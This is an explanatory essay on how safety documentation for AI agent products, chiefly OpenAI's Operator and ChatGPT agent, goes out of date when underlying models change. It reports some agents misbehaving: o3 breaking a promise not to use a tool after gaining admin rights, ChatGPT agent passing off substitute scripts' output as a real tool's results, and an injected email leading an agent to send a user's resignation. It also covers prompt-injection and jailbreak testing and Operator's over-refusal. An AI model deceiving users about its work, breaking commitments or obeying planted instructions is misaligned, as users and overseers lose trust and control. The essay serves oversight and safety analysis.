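# Safety documentation of AI agent products after their underlying model changes

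## What a system card covers and how a model change can outdate it

An AI agent product is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a table, editing code or writing a report from web sources. An AI model reads the request and chooses each step. The developer surrounds the model with tools, written instructions, an interface and safeguards. One such product was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which used a web browser on the user's behalf. Another is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

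Some developers publish a system card at launch that describes what the model or product can do, how they tested its safety and which safeguards they built. Developers sometimes replace the model later but keep the product's name, as OpenAI did when it moved Operator from GPT-4o to a newer model, o3, four months after launch. The original card's test results then apply to a model the product no longer uses. Its statements about the browser, the warnings or the monitoring may still be accurate, because they go out of date separately.

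### The layers of an agent product

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools the model can use, and the environment the agent runs in, including the files and websites it can access. The company notes that most policy discussion focuses on the model, but an agent's behaviour depends on all four. A well-trained model can still be attacked through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions.

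OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-4o further to produce Operator's underlying model. Supervised learning, which uses worked examples, taught the model to read screenshots and click in the right place. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, taught it to correct errors and adapt to unexpected events.

The trained model also receives instructions, which the developer places before every conversation. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), quotes a copy of Operator's instructions obtained by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Under these instructions, the model should ask the user for final confirmation before making a purchase, deleting something or sending a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

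The outermost layer consists of safeguards outside the model. Operator had a separate monitor that paused the task when the screen appeared to contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a web page, email or file to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Operator also blocked certain websites and had a "watch mode", which halted work on sensitive sites such as email when the user looked away. User confirmations belong partly to this layer and partly to the model, since they protect the user only if the model recognises that it should stop and ask.

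OpenAI's prompt injection tests show the effects of different safeguards unusually clearly. The company collected 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. Without any mitigation, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and the final model, which had additional training, was susceptible in 23%. With so few scenarios, each one changes the result by about three percentage points. OpenAI tested the monitor separately on 77 attempted injections, and it detected 99% of them. The company had raised that rate from 79% in one day, after a session of attacks by testers.

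The 23% figure describes one trained model, so it no longer applies once OpenAI replaces that model. The monitor's 99% figure can still apply after a model change if the monitor stays the same, but OpenAI could also change the monitor without changing the model. Similarly, some of the card's other main parts depend on the model and others don't.

| Part of the Operator card | Layer it describes | What would outdate it |
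|---|---|---|
| Refusal of 97% of harmful agent tasks | Model and its extra training | A model swap or further training |
| 13 errors in 100 everyday tasks | Model without safeguards | A model swap or further training |
| Confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it | Extra training, probably with the instructions | A new model or new instructions |
| 99% detection of prompt injections | Monitor | A new monitor or new kinds of attack |
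| Watch mode and blocked websites | Product design | A product decision |
| Ratings for severe risks | Original model and extra training | A more capable model or a new rating policy |

Later cards mark the boundaries more openly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) notes beside its prompt injection results that they cover only the model's behaviour, not all the defences. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), written for a model in its coding agent Codex, has separate chapters for baseline model tests, product safeguards such as the sandbox that isolates the agent, and safeguards specific to the model. For the next Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI confined the model chapter to that model's safety training and relied on the protections already in the Codex interfaces. This layout makes it easier to see which chapters a new model affects.

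### Five kinds of change

The clearest case is a model swap, in which the developer replaces a product's underlying model but keeps the product's name. A swap may not apply to every version of the product. When OpenAI moved Operator to o3, the version for outside developers stayed on GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025).

A developer's update to a model is harder to notice when the model keeps its public name. For example, the Operator card labels its comparison column "GPT-4o (latest version)", with no date or version number, so a later reader cannot tell which GPT-4o produced the scores.

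Developers can also change the tools, instructions or safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model works on a problem before answering. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume, but a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which one broader test later showed had reduced performance by 3%. Users complained that the model had gotten worse, although it had not changed. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests, but it had reversed all three changes by April 20.

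Routing sends some requests to a different model while the rest of the product stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, automated checks on Claude Opus 5.5 send certain cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and certain biology requests to Opus 5. The product shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that produced it. The checks cover everything the model reads, including search results and files, so material the user never typed can trigger the switch. The conversation then stays on the older model unless the user changes it back. An agent could therefore start a job on one model and finish it on another, each with its own test results.

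OpenAI's Codex similarly rerouted some requests, but gave users less notice. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a message in which the company said it planned to notify users when its cybersecurity checks rerouted their requests. In a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user published a log from February 12 in which a December 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.2 had produced the response. One log is weak evidence of how often this happened, but it is consistent with the company's message. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes showing users a message that their request needs additional checks, with an option to retry on a faster and possibly less capable model.

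Finally, a developer can merge a product into another or retire it. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, combined the browser from one OpenAI product, Operator, with the research abilities of another, deep research. After a merger, an old card may describe a product that no longer exists separately, but some of whose safeguards are still used in another product.

### Silent changes and stale documents

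A silent change is one the developer does not announce. A stale document still appears to describe a product, but some of its statements are no longer true. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

When OpenAI changed the model behind Operator, it published an addendum, a short supplement to an existing system card, the same day. The January card still described Operator as a product built on GPT-4o, so a reader who found only that card had outdated information.

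OpenAI's launch post for Operator described a process for finding new threats and quickly updating safeguards. If the company improves Operator's monitor without announcing it, the system card's statement that a monitor exists and receives rapid updates remains true, and only the detection rate needs to be retested.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows that a system card can accurately describe behaviour that users cannot see in use. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to tell users whenever certain checks sent a request to Opus 4.8. These checks covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the 319-page system card also described a safeguard that limited the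 model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without notifying users.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make this safeguard visible. Willison (2026) partly welcomed the reversal in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Once the company made the change, the card's original passage, which had been accurate, no longer matched the product and would remain outdated unless Anthropic revised it.

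### Four questions for a product's documentation

Four questions establish how far a safety document still applies after any of these changes.

1. **Does the document name the model now in use?** A public name may not settle this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers both configurations in one document. A useful identification needs the model's version and the configuration in which the product runs it.

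2. **Were its tests run on that model?** A document can name the new model and still contain inherited results, taken from another model without a repeat of the test. OpenAI did this even at Operator's launch. It carried over GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity, on the ground that using a screen and a cursor could plausibly affect only two of its severe-risk tests, one on biological threats and one on autonomy. The argument is reasonable for that pair of models. A different base model needs its own argument.

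3. **Are its safeguards still in place?** New model tests cannot answer this. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI listed watch mode, tight limits on network access from the agent's terminal and the removal of ChatGPT's memory as measures "at launch", and added to each that it might revisit the decision. A later reader needs some other source, such as dated release notes, to learn whether it did.

4. **Does its risk rating still apply?** The reasons behind a rating matter as much as the rating. Operator received "Low" for biological risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy by which the company rates a model's capacity to cause severe harm and decides on safeguards. It had succeeded in only 1% of attempts at the relevant tasks. OpenAI attributed much of this to trouble reading long, random-looking strings such as DNA sequences from screenshots. A successor that read the screen more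 reliably would remove that obstacle, even if it knew no more biology.

### How many products have a system card

Most agent products have no system card to which these questions could apply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products as they stood on December 31, 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates, keeping those that could act with limited supervision, had a wide audience or an important developer, and were available to the public for general tasks without much set-up. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including its price and emergency stop, using public information and without testing the agents. A second annotator reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four sent substantive comments.

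Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 safety fields across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms had the highest share of safety fields without information, at 66%, and chat products had the lowest, at 44%. For 25 products, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests. These figures cover only what companies published, and a company may have run tests without releasing the results.

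Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for four products: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A University of Cambridge article on the study describes these cards as formal documents covering everything from autonomy and behaviour to real-world risks. But one of the study's case studies counts only two dedicated cards, for ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers do not explain the difference, which probably comes from how they treated safety information that developers had put in a model's card.

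Claude Code was the only product in the survey with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those fields point to the system card for one model, Claude Opus 4.5. The survey lists the product's underlying model as any Claude model, with a default that depends on the user's subscription. The safety documentation therefore relied on tests of a model that a given user might not be running.

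Many other developers do not make the models their products use. Most of the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine of the 13 business platforms let customers choose among models from several providers. On those platforms, a customer can switch models from a menu.

The surveys were not designed to track such changes. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which covered 67 systems at the end of 2024, by design grouped different releases of an agent, and versions running on different models, under a single entry. The 2025 edition has a field for the model, with its exact version where available, and another for the scope and results of safety tests. None of its 45 fields records whether the developer ran those tests on the model that the product now uses.

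## Operator's change from GPT-4o to o3

Readers can check most of this for Operator by comparing the full system card of January 23, 2025, with the five-page addendum of May 23. OpenAI announced the model change, so the question is how much of the original card the addendum updated.

### The January card

Before its formal tests, OpenAI had people attack the system to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Employees started with a version without safeguards. OpenAI then added some safeguards and gave access to outside testers in twenty countries. These testers avoided tasks that could cause real damage and sometimes built mock websites or emails instead, so OpenAI cautioned that they might not have found the worst cases.

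The card covers harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model and attacks by websites. Operator refused almost all harmful requests, but it also refused many harmless ones. On a standard test written for ChatGPT, it complied with only 55% of the harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

The model made 13 errors in 100 everyday tasks, and users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The main remedy was to have users confirm actions. The model asked for confirmation 92% of the time in a test of 607 tasks, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations removed about 90% of the risk from mistakes. The model also had to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions, and did so 94% of the time.

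OpenAI manually reviewed the prompt injection scenarios that still fooled the final model. It found only one truly concerning, and the separate monitor caught that one. The monitor rarely interrupted ordinary work, flagging 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

OpenAI carried over GPT-4o's risk ratings of "Medium" for persuasion and "Low" for cybersecurity. Operator received "Low" in the two categories with new tests.

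The biological test, which OpenAI calls biorisk tooling, measured whether the agent could use online tools to complete a step in making a biological agent. In one published example, Operator reached the upload stage on a DNA supplier's website in all 10 attempts. In another, it ran a protein-structure program in an online notebook in 2 of 10 attempts. In the last, it found the right page of a gene database every time but never copied the sequence correctly. The average success rate across these three published examples is 40%, but the rate for the whole set was 1%. OpenAI calls the examples representative but doesn't give the number of tasks, so the two rates are hard to reconcile.

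The autonomy test measured whether the agent could acquire resources and run AI models by itself. Operator worked on a Mac desktop, with 10 attempts per task and up to 400 steps per attempt. It rented a powerful processor from a cloud provider in 60% of attempts but never completed the other two main tasks, which required more coding and terminal work. It often misread passwords and wallet addresses because it copied them visually. It created a Bitcoin wallet, one of the smaller tasks, in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

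The "Low" rating for autonomy therefore depended partly on the model's trouble with text on a screen, as the biological rating did.

### What OpenAI tested again

For the addendum, OpenAI reran its main product tests on the new model, which it calls o3 Operator.

| Test | GPT-4o-based Operator | o3 Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refusal of prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
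| Refusal of searches for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% |
| Over-refusal (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Confirmation when needed | 92% | 94% |
| Susceptibility to prompt injection (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |

Over-refusal changed the most. The new model refused fewer legitimate requests and slightly more harmful ones, so greater caution alone doesn't explain its higher refusal scores. But the January card doesn't contain the 0.30 baseline. Its only over-refusal result is the 55% compliance rate on ChatGPT prompts, which would correspond to 0.45.

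The gain in confirmations is about 12 of the 607 tasks, if each counts equally. OpenAI says the new model asked for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test, but doesn't give the number of transactions or the old model's rate. OpenAI also reviewed nine scenarios in which the agent might leak private data, and judged the remaining risk low.

The prompt injection result changed by about one scenario out of 31, which is too small a difference to establish an improvement. The choice of scenarios is a bigger limitation, because all of them had worked on earlier versions of the old model. The rerun therefore shows how o3 Operator handles its predecessor's weak points and can't reveal an attack that works only on the new model. Further red teaming might have found such an attack, but the addendum doesn't report any.

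OpenAI also reran its standard test for harmful content in conversation. Of the 11 categories with scores for both models, eight stayed at 100% and three fell by one or two points. These declines don't contradict the company's statement that results "match or exceed" those of the old model, because it made that statement when introducing the product-specific tests.

### What it inherited, kept or left out

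In May, OpenAI covered the rest of the January card less evenly. The following table sorts that material, and the addendum's additions, by what OpenAI reported.

| Treatment in the addendum | Contents |
|---|---|
| Retested, with scores | Harmful content, one jailbreak test, harmful agent tasks, over-refusal, confirmations, prompt injection |
| Checked, without scores | Biology tests, nine data-leak scenarios |
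| Inherited from o3 | Ratings for severe risks, basic safety training |
| Unchanged | Prompt injection monitor |
| Described again, without a new result | Watch mode, refusal of banking and other high-stakes tasks |
| No new result reported | Biorisk tooling, autonomous replication, errors in 100 everyday tasks, harder refusal tests, three other jailbreak tests, outside red teaming of Operator |

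The monitor did not change, so its detection rate should still hold. Its false alarm rate is a little less certain because OpenAI measured it on screens that the GPT-4o model visited.

Other safeguards are harder to trace. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the research post that accompanied the launch, gives gambling sites and gun retailers as examples of websites that Operator blocked. The addendum's list of safeguards includes rate limits and fraud monitoring but omits the blocked websites. OpenAI states that it used the same layered approach as before, so the block probably remained. Neither document sets out the model's written instructions, which also affect its resistance to prompt injection.

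OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16. OpenAI rated o3 below "High", the level that requires special safeguards before release, in biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It applied the same three ratings to o3 Operator because that model had received little additional training, had no built-in coding environment or terminal, and did worse than o3 on biology tests.

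OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) supports this approach. Under it, a model fine-tuned from one below "High" capability normally needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase. OpenAI had also tested o3 extensively, and outside organisations had examined it before release. Repeating all that work for a variant with fewer tools would probably have added little.

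But the biology check doesn't address the weakness that OpenAI found in January. The o3 card lists four biology tests, which cover planning biological threats, virology, errors in laboratory protocols and practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. None requires the model to operate a supplier's website or copy a sequence from a screen. o3 Operator could do worse than o3 on all four tests and still do much better than its predecessor on biorisk tooling.

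VentureBeat (2025), drawing on OpenAI's release notes, reported that Operator's score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from 38.1 to 42.9 with o3. OpenAI thought the real gain might be closer to 20 points because of limitations in the automatic grading. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and the use of tools, the score rose from 12.3 to 62.2. The addendum contains none of these results. They are a good reason to repeat the test, though they don't show that the new model could copy a DNA sequence correctly.

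OpenAI's policy makes the omission more surprising. In the April version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said its current biological evaluations tested both the information a model can provide and its ability to use relevant tools, such as ordering materials online. It referred readers to the Operator card for more on its evaluations. Yet neither the o3 card nor the Operator addendum reports a biorisk tooling result.

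The lack of a terminal is a better argument for leaving out the autonomy tests. OpenAI had run those on a full desktop, which gave the agent more access than the product's remote browser. But a browser can still reach coding tools on the web, and one of January's biology tasks used an online notebook that runs code.

A new base model can also bring new faults. The o3 card summarises tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In one test, o3 promised not to use a tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used it. Apollo thought catastrophic harm unlikely but warned that, without proper monitoring, smaller harms could occur, such as a model misleading its user about a mistake. This matters for an agent that can send email and place orders. As OpenAI describes it, the confirmation test measures whether Operator asks before acting, but not whether the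 model accurately reports what it is about to do or has done.

### Results that can't be compared

Even where both documents cover the same subject, their results aren't always directly comparable. The risk ratings are the clearest example, because OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on April 15, between the two releases.

| January 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: Low | Biological and chemical: below High |
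| Cybersecurity: Low | Cybersecurity: below High |
| Persuasion: Medium | No rating |
| Model autonomy: Low | AI self-improvement: below High |

OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role in its work. It removed persuasion, saying that it didn't fit the policy's definition of severe harm and that other policies would handle the risk. It also split model autonomy into self-improvement, which became a rated category, and autonomous replication, which became a subject for further research. This explains why the addendum has no rating for autonomous replication, although the January result still had no replacement.

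The new scale also hides a possible increase in biological risk. The GPT-4o-based Operator was rated "Low", but the addendum rates its successor only as "below High", which could describe a model that would once have received "Low" or one just short of the "High" threshold. The successor was based on o3, which was much closer to that threshold than GPT-4o. In the o3 card, OpenAI warned that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would count as "High".

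The old and new models' scores on personal data can't be compared directly. In January, Operator scored 100% in a single category for sensitive personal data, which OpenAI later replaced with more detailed categories. o3 Operator scored 100% on "restricted" data but 92% on "semi-restricted" data, its lowest score in the table. The addendum has no results for the old model in either category. OpenAI explains that it created the "restricted" test after Operator's launch and then changed its testing infrastructure to support models based on o3, so it could no longer run the new tests on the old model.

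These documents therefore don't show whether changing the model made Operator worse at protecting semi-restricted data. The ordinary o3 model scored 100% on the same test, and the addendum doesn't explain the eight-point gap.

The January card and the addendum give conflicting scores for the GPT-4o version of Operator on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). The January card gives Operator 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.37 on "goodness@0.1", which measures safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. The addendum gives o3 Operator 0.97 and "4o Operator" 0.37, and calls the metric "not_unsafe".

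The addendum's figure for the old Operator matches January's figure for GPT-4o, which was a different model. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The new model's 0.97 is high either way, but the two documents don't show how much the swap improved resistance to jailbreaks.

Reports of the product's performance also conflict. VentureBeat reported that Operator's score on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, rose from 48.1 to 62.9. But OpenAI had reported 58.1 for the original model in January, which would make the gain about 5 points instead of 15.

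### The version for developers

The January card still described a model in use after May 23, when OpenAI moved Operator to o3 but left the developer version on GPT-4o. OpenAI had released that version to selected developers in March as computer-use-preview. *New tools for building agents*, an announcement on the company's developer forum, described it as "the same model that powers Operator in ChatGPT", which was no longer true after the May change.

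OpenAI had added a section on the developer version to the Operator card on March 11. In it, OpenAI warned that developers could change the model's instructions, which made jailbreaks easier, and could use the model outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might do more damage. The company had developers test for these added risks, kept Operator's checks for prompt injections and sensitive websites, and recommended human oversight because the model was not yet reliable at operating a whole computer.

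After the swap, someone using Operator in ChatGPT needed the addendum and the parts of the January card it relied on. A developer using computer-use-preview needed the January card with its March section. The problem with the personal-data tests affected these developers too, because OpenAI had stopped supporting the new tests on the old Operator model while it still offered a version based on GPT-4o.

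Developers had better information than ordinary users about the model's version. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *computer-use-preview*, lists a single snapshot, dated March 11, 2025. A developer could request that snapshot by name and know that it would stay the same. Neither Operator document gives a dated version of the model in the consumer product.

Information about the model's retirement was less clear. In an undated forum thread, *Is computer-use-preview retiring with no replacement?*, a customer using the model through Microsoft's Azure service described a notice that it would retire on January 14. The date later moved to April. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI's own list of retirements didn't include the model.

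According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement on April 22, 2026, and shut it down on July 23. This gave developers three months, although OpenAI's policy allows as little as two weeks for preview models. The GPT-4o-based version had remained available to developers for 14 months after the consumer product switched to o3. The o3 version of Operator was the current consumer product for only eight weeks before OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent.

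OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement, so developers also faced a change of model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes general-purpose models that can operate a computer through a built-in tool. It advises developers to treat the rules for user confirmation as part of their product's design. The 92% confirmation rate in the January card does not measure how often one of these newer models would ask for confirmation, or how well a developer's own rules would work.

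### Was a short addendum enough?

There is a good case for the short format. OpenAI published the addendum on the day of the swap, when users needed it. Most of the product's safeguards had not changed, and o3 already had a long system card, only five weeks old. Placing old and new results side by side also made the differences easier to find than a second full card would have. The release was limited to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, so fewer people were exposed to any problem the tests had missed. OpenAI still uses the format, and its list of safety publications, *Deployment safety*, includes several addenda for GPT-6 models.

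The main drawback is that readers have to assemble the full account themselves, using the January Operator card for the safeguards, the o3 card for the severe-risk tests, and the Preparedness Framework to understand why the ratings changed. The documents are also poorly connected. OpenAI (2025) links to the addendum from the web page for the o3 card, so readers who start with the new model can find it easily, but those who start with the product may not. OpenAI had called the Operator card "a living document" and updated it for developers in March, but as late as July 2026 its page had no notice of the model change.

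A short update can also draw attention to the results that improved. VentureBeat repeated the new figures for confirmations and prompt injection and described the upgrade as reducing risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* mentioned the additional safety training. Neither article noted that the biorisk tooling and autonomy tests had no new results, understandably, since the addendum doesn't either. A reader can find the omissions only by comparing the documents, and even then can't tell whether OpenAI skipped a test or ran it without publishing the result.

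The addendum's length seems to me a smaller problem than its silence about these tests.

OpenAI could have used half a page to list the January tests it had not repeated, with a reason for each. It could have cited the product's limited access and the revised policy as reasons for not repeating the autonomous replication testing. Its decision not to repeat the biorisk tooling testing would have been harder to explain, given the basis for Operator's earlier "Low" rating.

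## Operator's merger into ChatGPT agent, and that product's end

On July 17, 2025, eight weeks after moving Operator to o3, OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which took over its work on websites. OpenAI published a full system card for the new product, far more thorough than the addendum it had published for Operator in May. It then kept ChatGPT agent running for about a year, but there is much less public information about that period.

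### What the merger added

Operator could click and type on websites but couldn't analyse in depth what it found. Deep research, a separate OpenAI product that writes reports from web sources, couldn't log in to a site or use its controls. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), users often gave Operator tasks that suited deep research better.

OpenAI combined Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent, using a new model from the o3 family. The model worked on a virtual computer with a visual browser like Operator's, a text-only browser for simpler lookups, and a terminal for running code. Users could also link it to apps such as Gmail and Google Drive.

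Combining these tools made prompt injection more dangerous, because the agent could read a private email, encounter a hidden instruction on a web page and have several ways to send the email's contents elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged that the product's "overall risk profile is higher" even with its new safeguards. OpenAI also made ChatGPT agent available to Plus and Team subscribers, whereas only Pro subscribers had been able to use o3 Operator.

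OpenAI didn't explain why it published a full system card, but its reasons for publishing a short document in May no longer applied. o3 Operator had inherited o3's ratings for severe risks partly because it had little additional training and no terminal. ChatGPT agent was a new model with a terminal. It also received a higher rating for biological risk, so OpenAI had new safeguards to test and describe.

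### From "below High" to "High" in biology

In May, OpenAI rated o3 Operator below "High" for biological and chemical risk. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as "High". It called the decision precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company argued that a series of small gains could together put a model past it.

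Much of the evidence for a gain came from tasks that required finding and combining sources. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also gave it ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The merger itself probably contributed to the higher rating, since the agent's web research ability came from deep research.

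The merger also weakened the basis for Operator's original "Low" rating. In January, Operator had failed many biology tasks because it misread long strings in screenshots, but ChatGPT agent could read pages as text and process files with code. The card has no new result for the January biorisk tooling test, but SecureBio tested the agent on some comparable tasks. It almost always succeeded at writing code to design DNA fragments, and it partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen.

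When ChatGPT agent couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

The agent also appeared to change during SecureBio's testing. It began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds instead of working through long chains of searches and code. Its scores on two small sets of laboratory questions fell below o3's. The card describes the change but doesn't give its cause or mention whether SecureBio repeated the questions afterwards.

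Because of the "High" rating, safeguards covered all of the agent's traffic. A fast model flagged biology-related content, and a second, reasoning model checked whether it was safe to show the user. In tests, the first model caught 96% of biology content, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set.

Some outside testing of these safeguards used earlier versions. The UK AI Security Institute began with o3 and an older set of protections. It found seven universal attacks (methods that defeat the protections across many requests), which also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing, so the card has no result from the institute for the patched system.

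OpenAI reported no new test of autonomous replication, although the agent now had a terminal with restricted internet access. The system card does cover AI self-improvement, and reports that the agent did no better than o3 on coding and research tasks.

### Better at some things, worse at others

The card includes scores for both versions of Operator beside several of the agent's own. Higher is better in every row.

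| Test | GPT-4o Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting theft of data the agent would first have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

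ChatGPT agent did better than o3 Operator only at ignoring irrelevant instructions, and it did substantially worse on two tests. It failed in 33% of the cases where an attacker tried to make it fetch and leak data, up from 25%. It also wrongly accepted 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, up from 2%. Its scores for confirmations and for protecting data already in the conversation fell by only one or two points, which may mean little, especially as the card doesn't give the number of cases in these tests.

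ChatGPT agent did at least slightly better than the GPT-4o version of Operator on everything except financial refusals. But by July, Operator users had been on o3 for two months, so for them the change brought both gains and losses.

OpenAI doesn't comment on the declines and calls the agent's protections its strongest set so far. That could still be true, because the prompt injection scores cover only the model. The agent also asked for confirmation in every test case that involved completing a financial transaction. But unlike the January card, this one has no detection rate for the monitors that look for prompt injections, so readers can't tell whether the monitors made up for the model's weaker resistance to data theft.

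The May addendum reported higher confirmation rates for the two Operator versions, 92% and 94%, than the July card did. OpenAI notes that limitations of the test made the agent's rate too low, which may also explain the lower Operator figures in the July card. Comparing the agent's 91% with the addendum's 94% gives a three-point drop, instead of the one-point drop in the July card.

The agent refused 97% of disallowed financial activities such as gambling, and the card leaves the space for earlier results blank. In May, o3 Operator scored 100% in what appears to be the same category. The card also has no over-refusal score for agent tasks, although that measure changed the most when Operator moved to o3.

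ChatGPT agent closed one of the gaps from May. o3 Operator had scored only 92% on protecting "semi-restricted" personal data, with no explanation for the low score, while ChatGPT agent scored 99.6% in the equivalent category.

### Three safeguards "at launch"

Watch mode and the limits on memory and the terminal were the only safeguards that OpenAI described just as measures "at launch". The agent could not use ChatGPT's memory, because doing so might have leaked personal details to an attacker. Its terminal could reach the internet only to download images and certain datasets.

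OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it would continue to adjust how much oversight the agent required from users. But the card still had no revision note in June 2026, and OpenAI hasn't announced a change to any of the three in its release notes.

The AI Agent Index, which surveyed products as they stood at the end of 2025, gives contradictory information about memory in its *ChatGPT Agent* entry. The entry describes the agent as able to use chat history and stored memories, but under safety measures it says that OpenAI disabled memory at launch. OpenAI may have turned memory on by the end of 2025, or the first statement may describe ChatGPT in general.

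The terminal probably stayed restricted for at least some months, since the Index describes its network access as limited. But that description could come from the July card, so it is weak evidence that the terminal was still restricted in December.

The best later evidence is about watch mode. In September 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still described it as requiring supervision "on certain sites". The page doesn't list the sites, so OpenAI could have shortened the list without making the description wrong.

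### No public record of later models

OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever said which models ran ChatGPT agent after its launch. In September 2026, the product's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), had only two entries, and neither named a model. The first announced the launch, and the second, from August 8, 2025, extended the product to Enterprise and Edu plans. At that time, the page was also labeled as updated eight days earlier, so a recent date on such a page doesn't mean that OpenAI has recorded anything new.

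In its main notes, the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. None of these entries mentions agent mode, the setting that started ChatGPT agent.

The Index entry lists GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5, and GPT-4o as "currently available", beside a link to the July 2025 card. If the agent had run on these models, most of the card's test results would have been out of date within months.

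But the list is poor evidence of what the agent used, because it closely matches ChatGPT's general model menu in late 2025. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o had returned to the menu for paying users in August, and GPT-5 remained as an older option after GPT-5.1 arrived on November 12. The list also omits GPT-5.2, released on December 11, which suggests the researchers copied it from the menu in the weeks before.

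This uncertainty affects nearly every score in the card, and users had no public way to resolve it.

### The agent in the Atlas browser

OpenAI did confirm one model change in a related product, Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in that it launched on October 21, 2025. OpenAI offered agent mode in Atlas as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business users, and SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as an enhanced version of the agent mode already in ChatGPT.

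ChatGPT agent and the Atlas agent differed mainly in where they worked. ChatGPT agent used a remote browser on a virtual computer, so users had to log in to sites there before it could act for them. The Atlas agent worked inside the user's own browser, where they might already be logged in to email, shops and a bank. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's security chief pointed to watch mode and a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without the user's credentials. By then, early users had published prompt injections that worked on Atlas.

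In December, OpenAI announced that it had trained a new model for the Atlas agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the automated attacker that led to this change, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to find successful prompt injections. The attacker could test an attack in a simulator, which returned the target agent's reasoning and actions, and then revise the attack before submitting it.

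This produced attacks that OpenAI's human testers had not found. In one, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to their chief executive.

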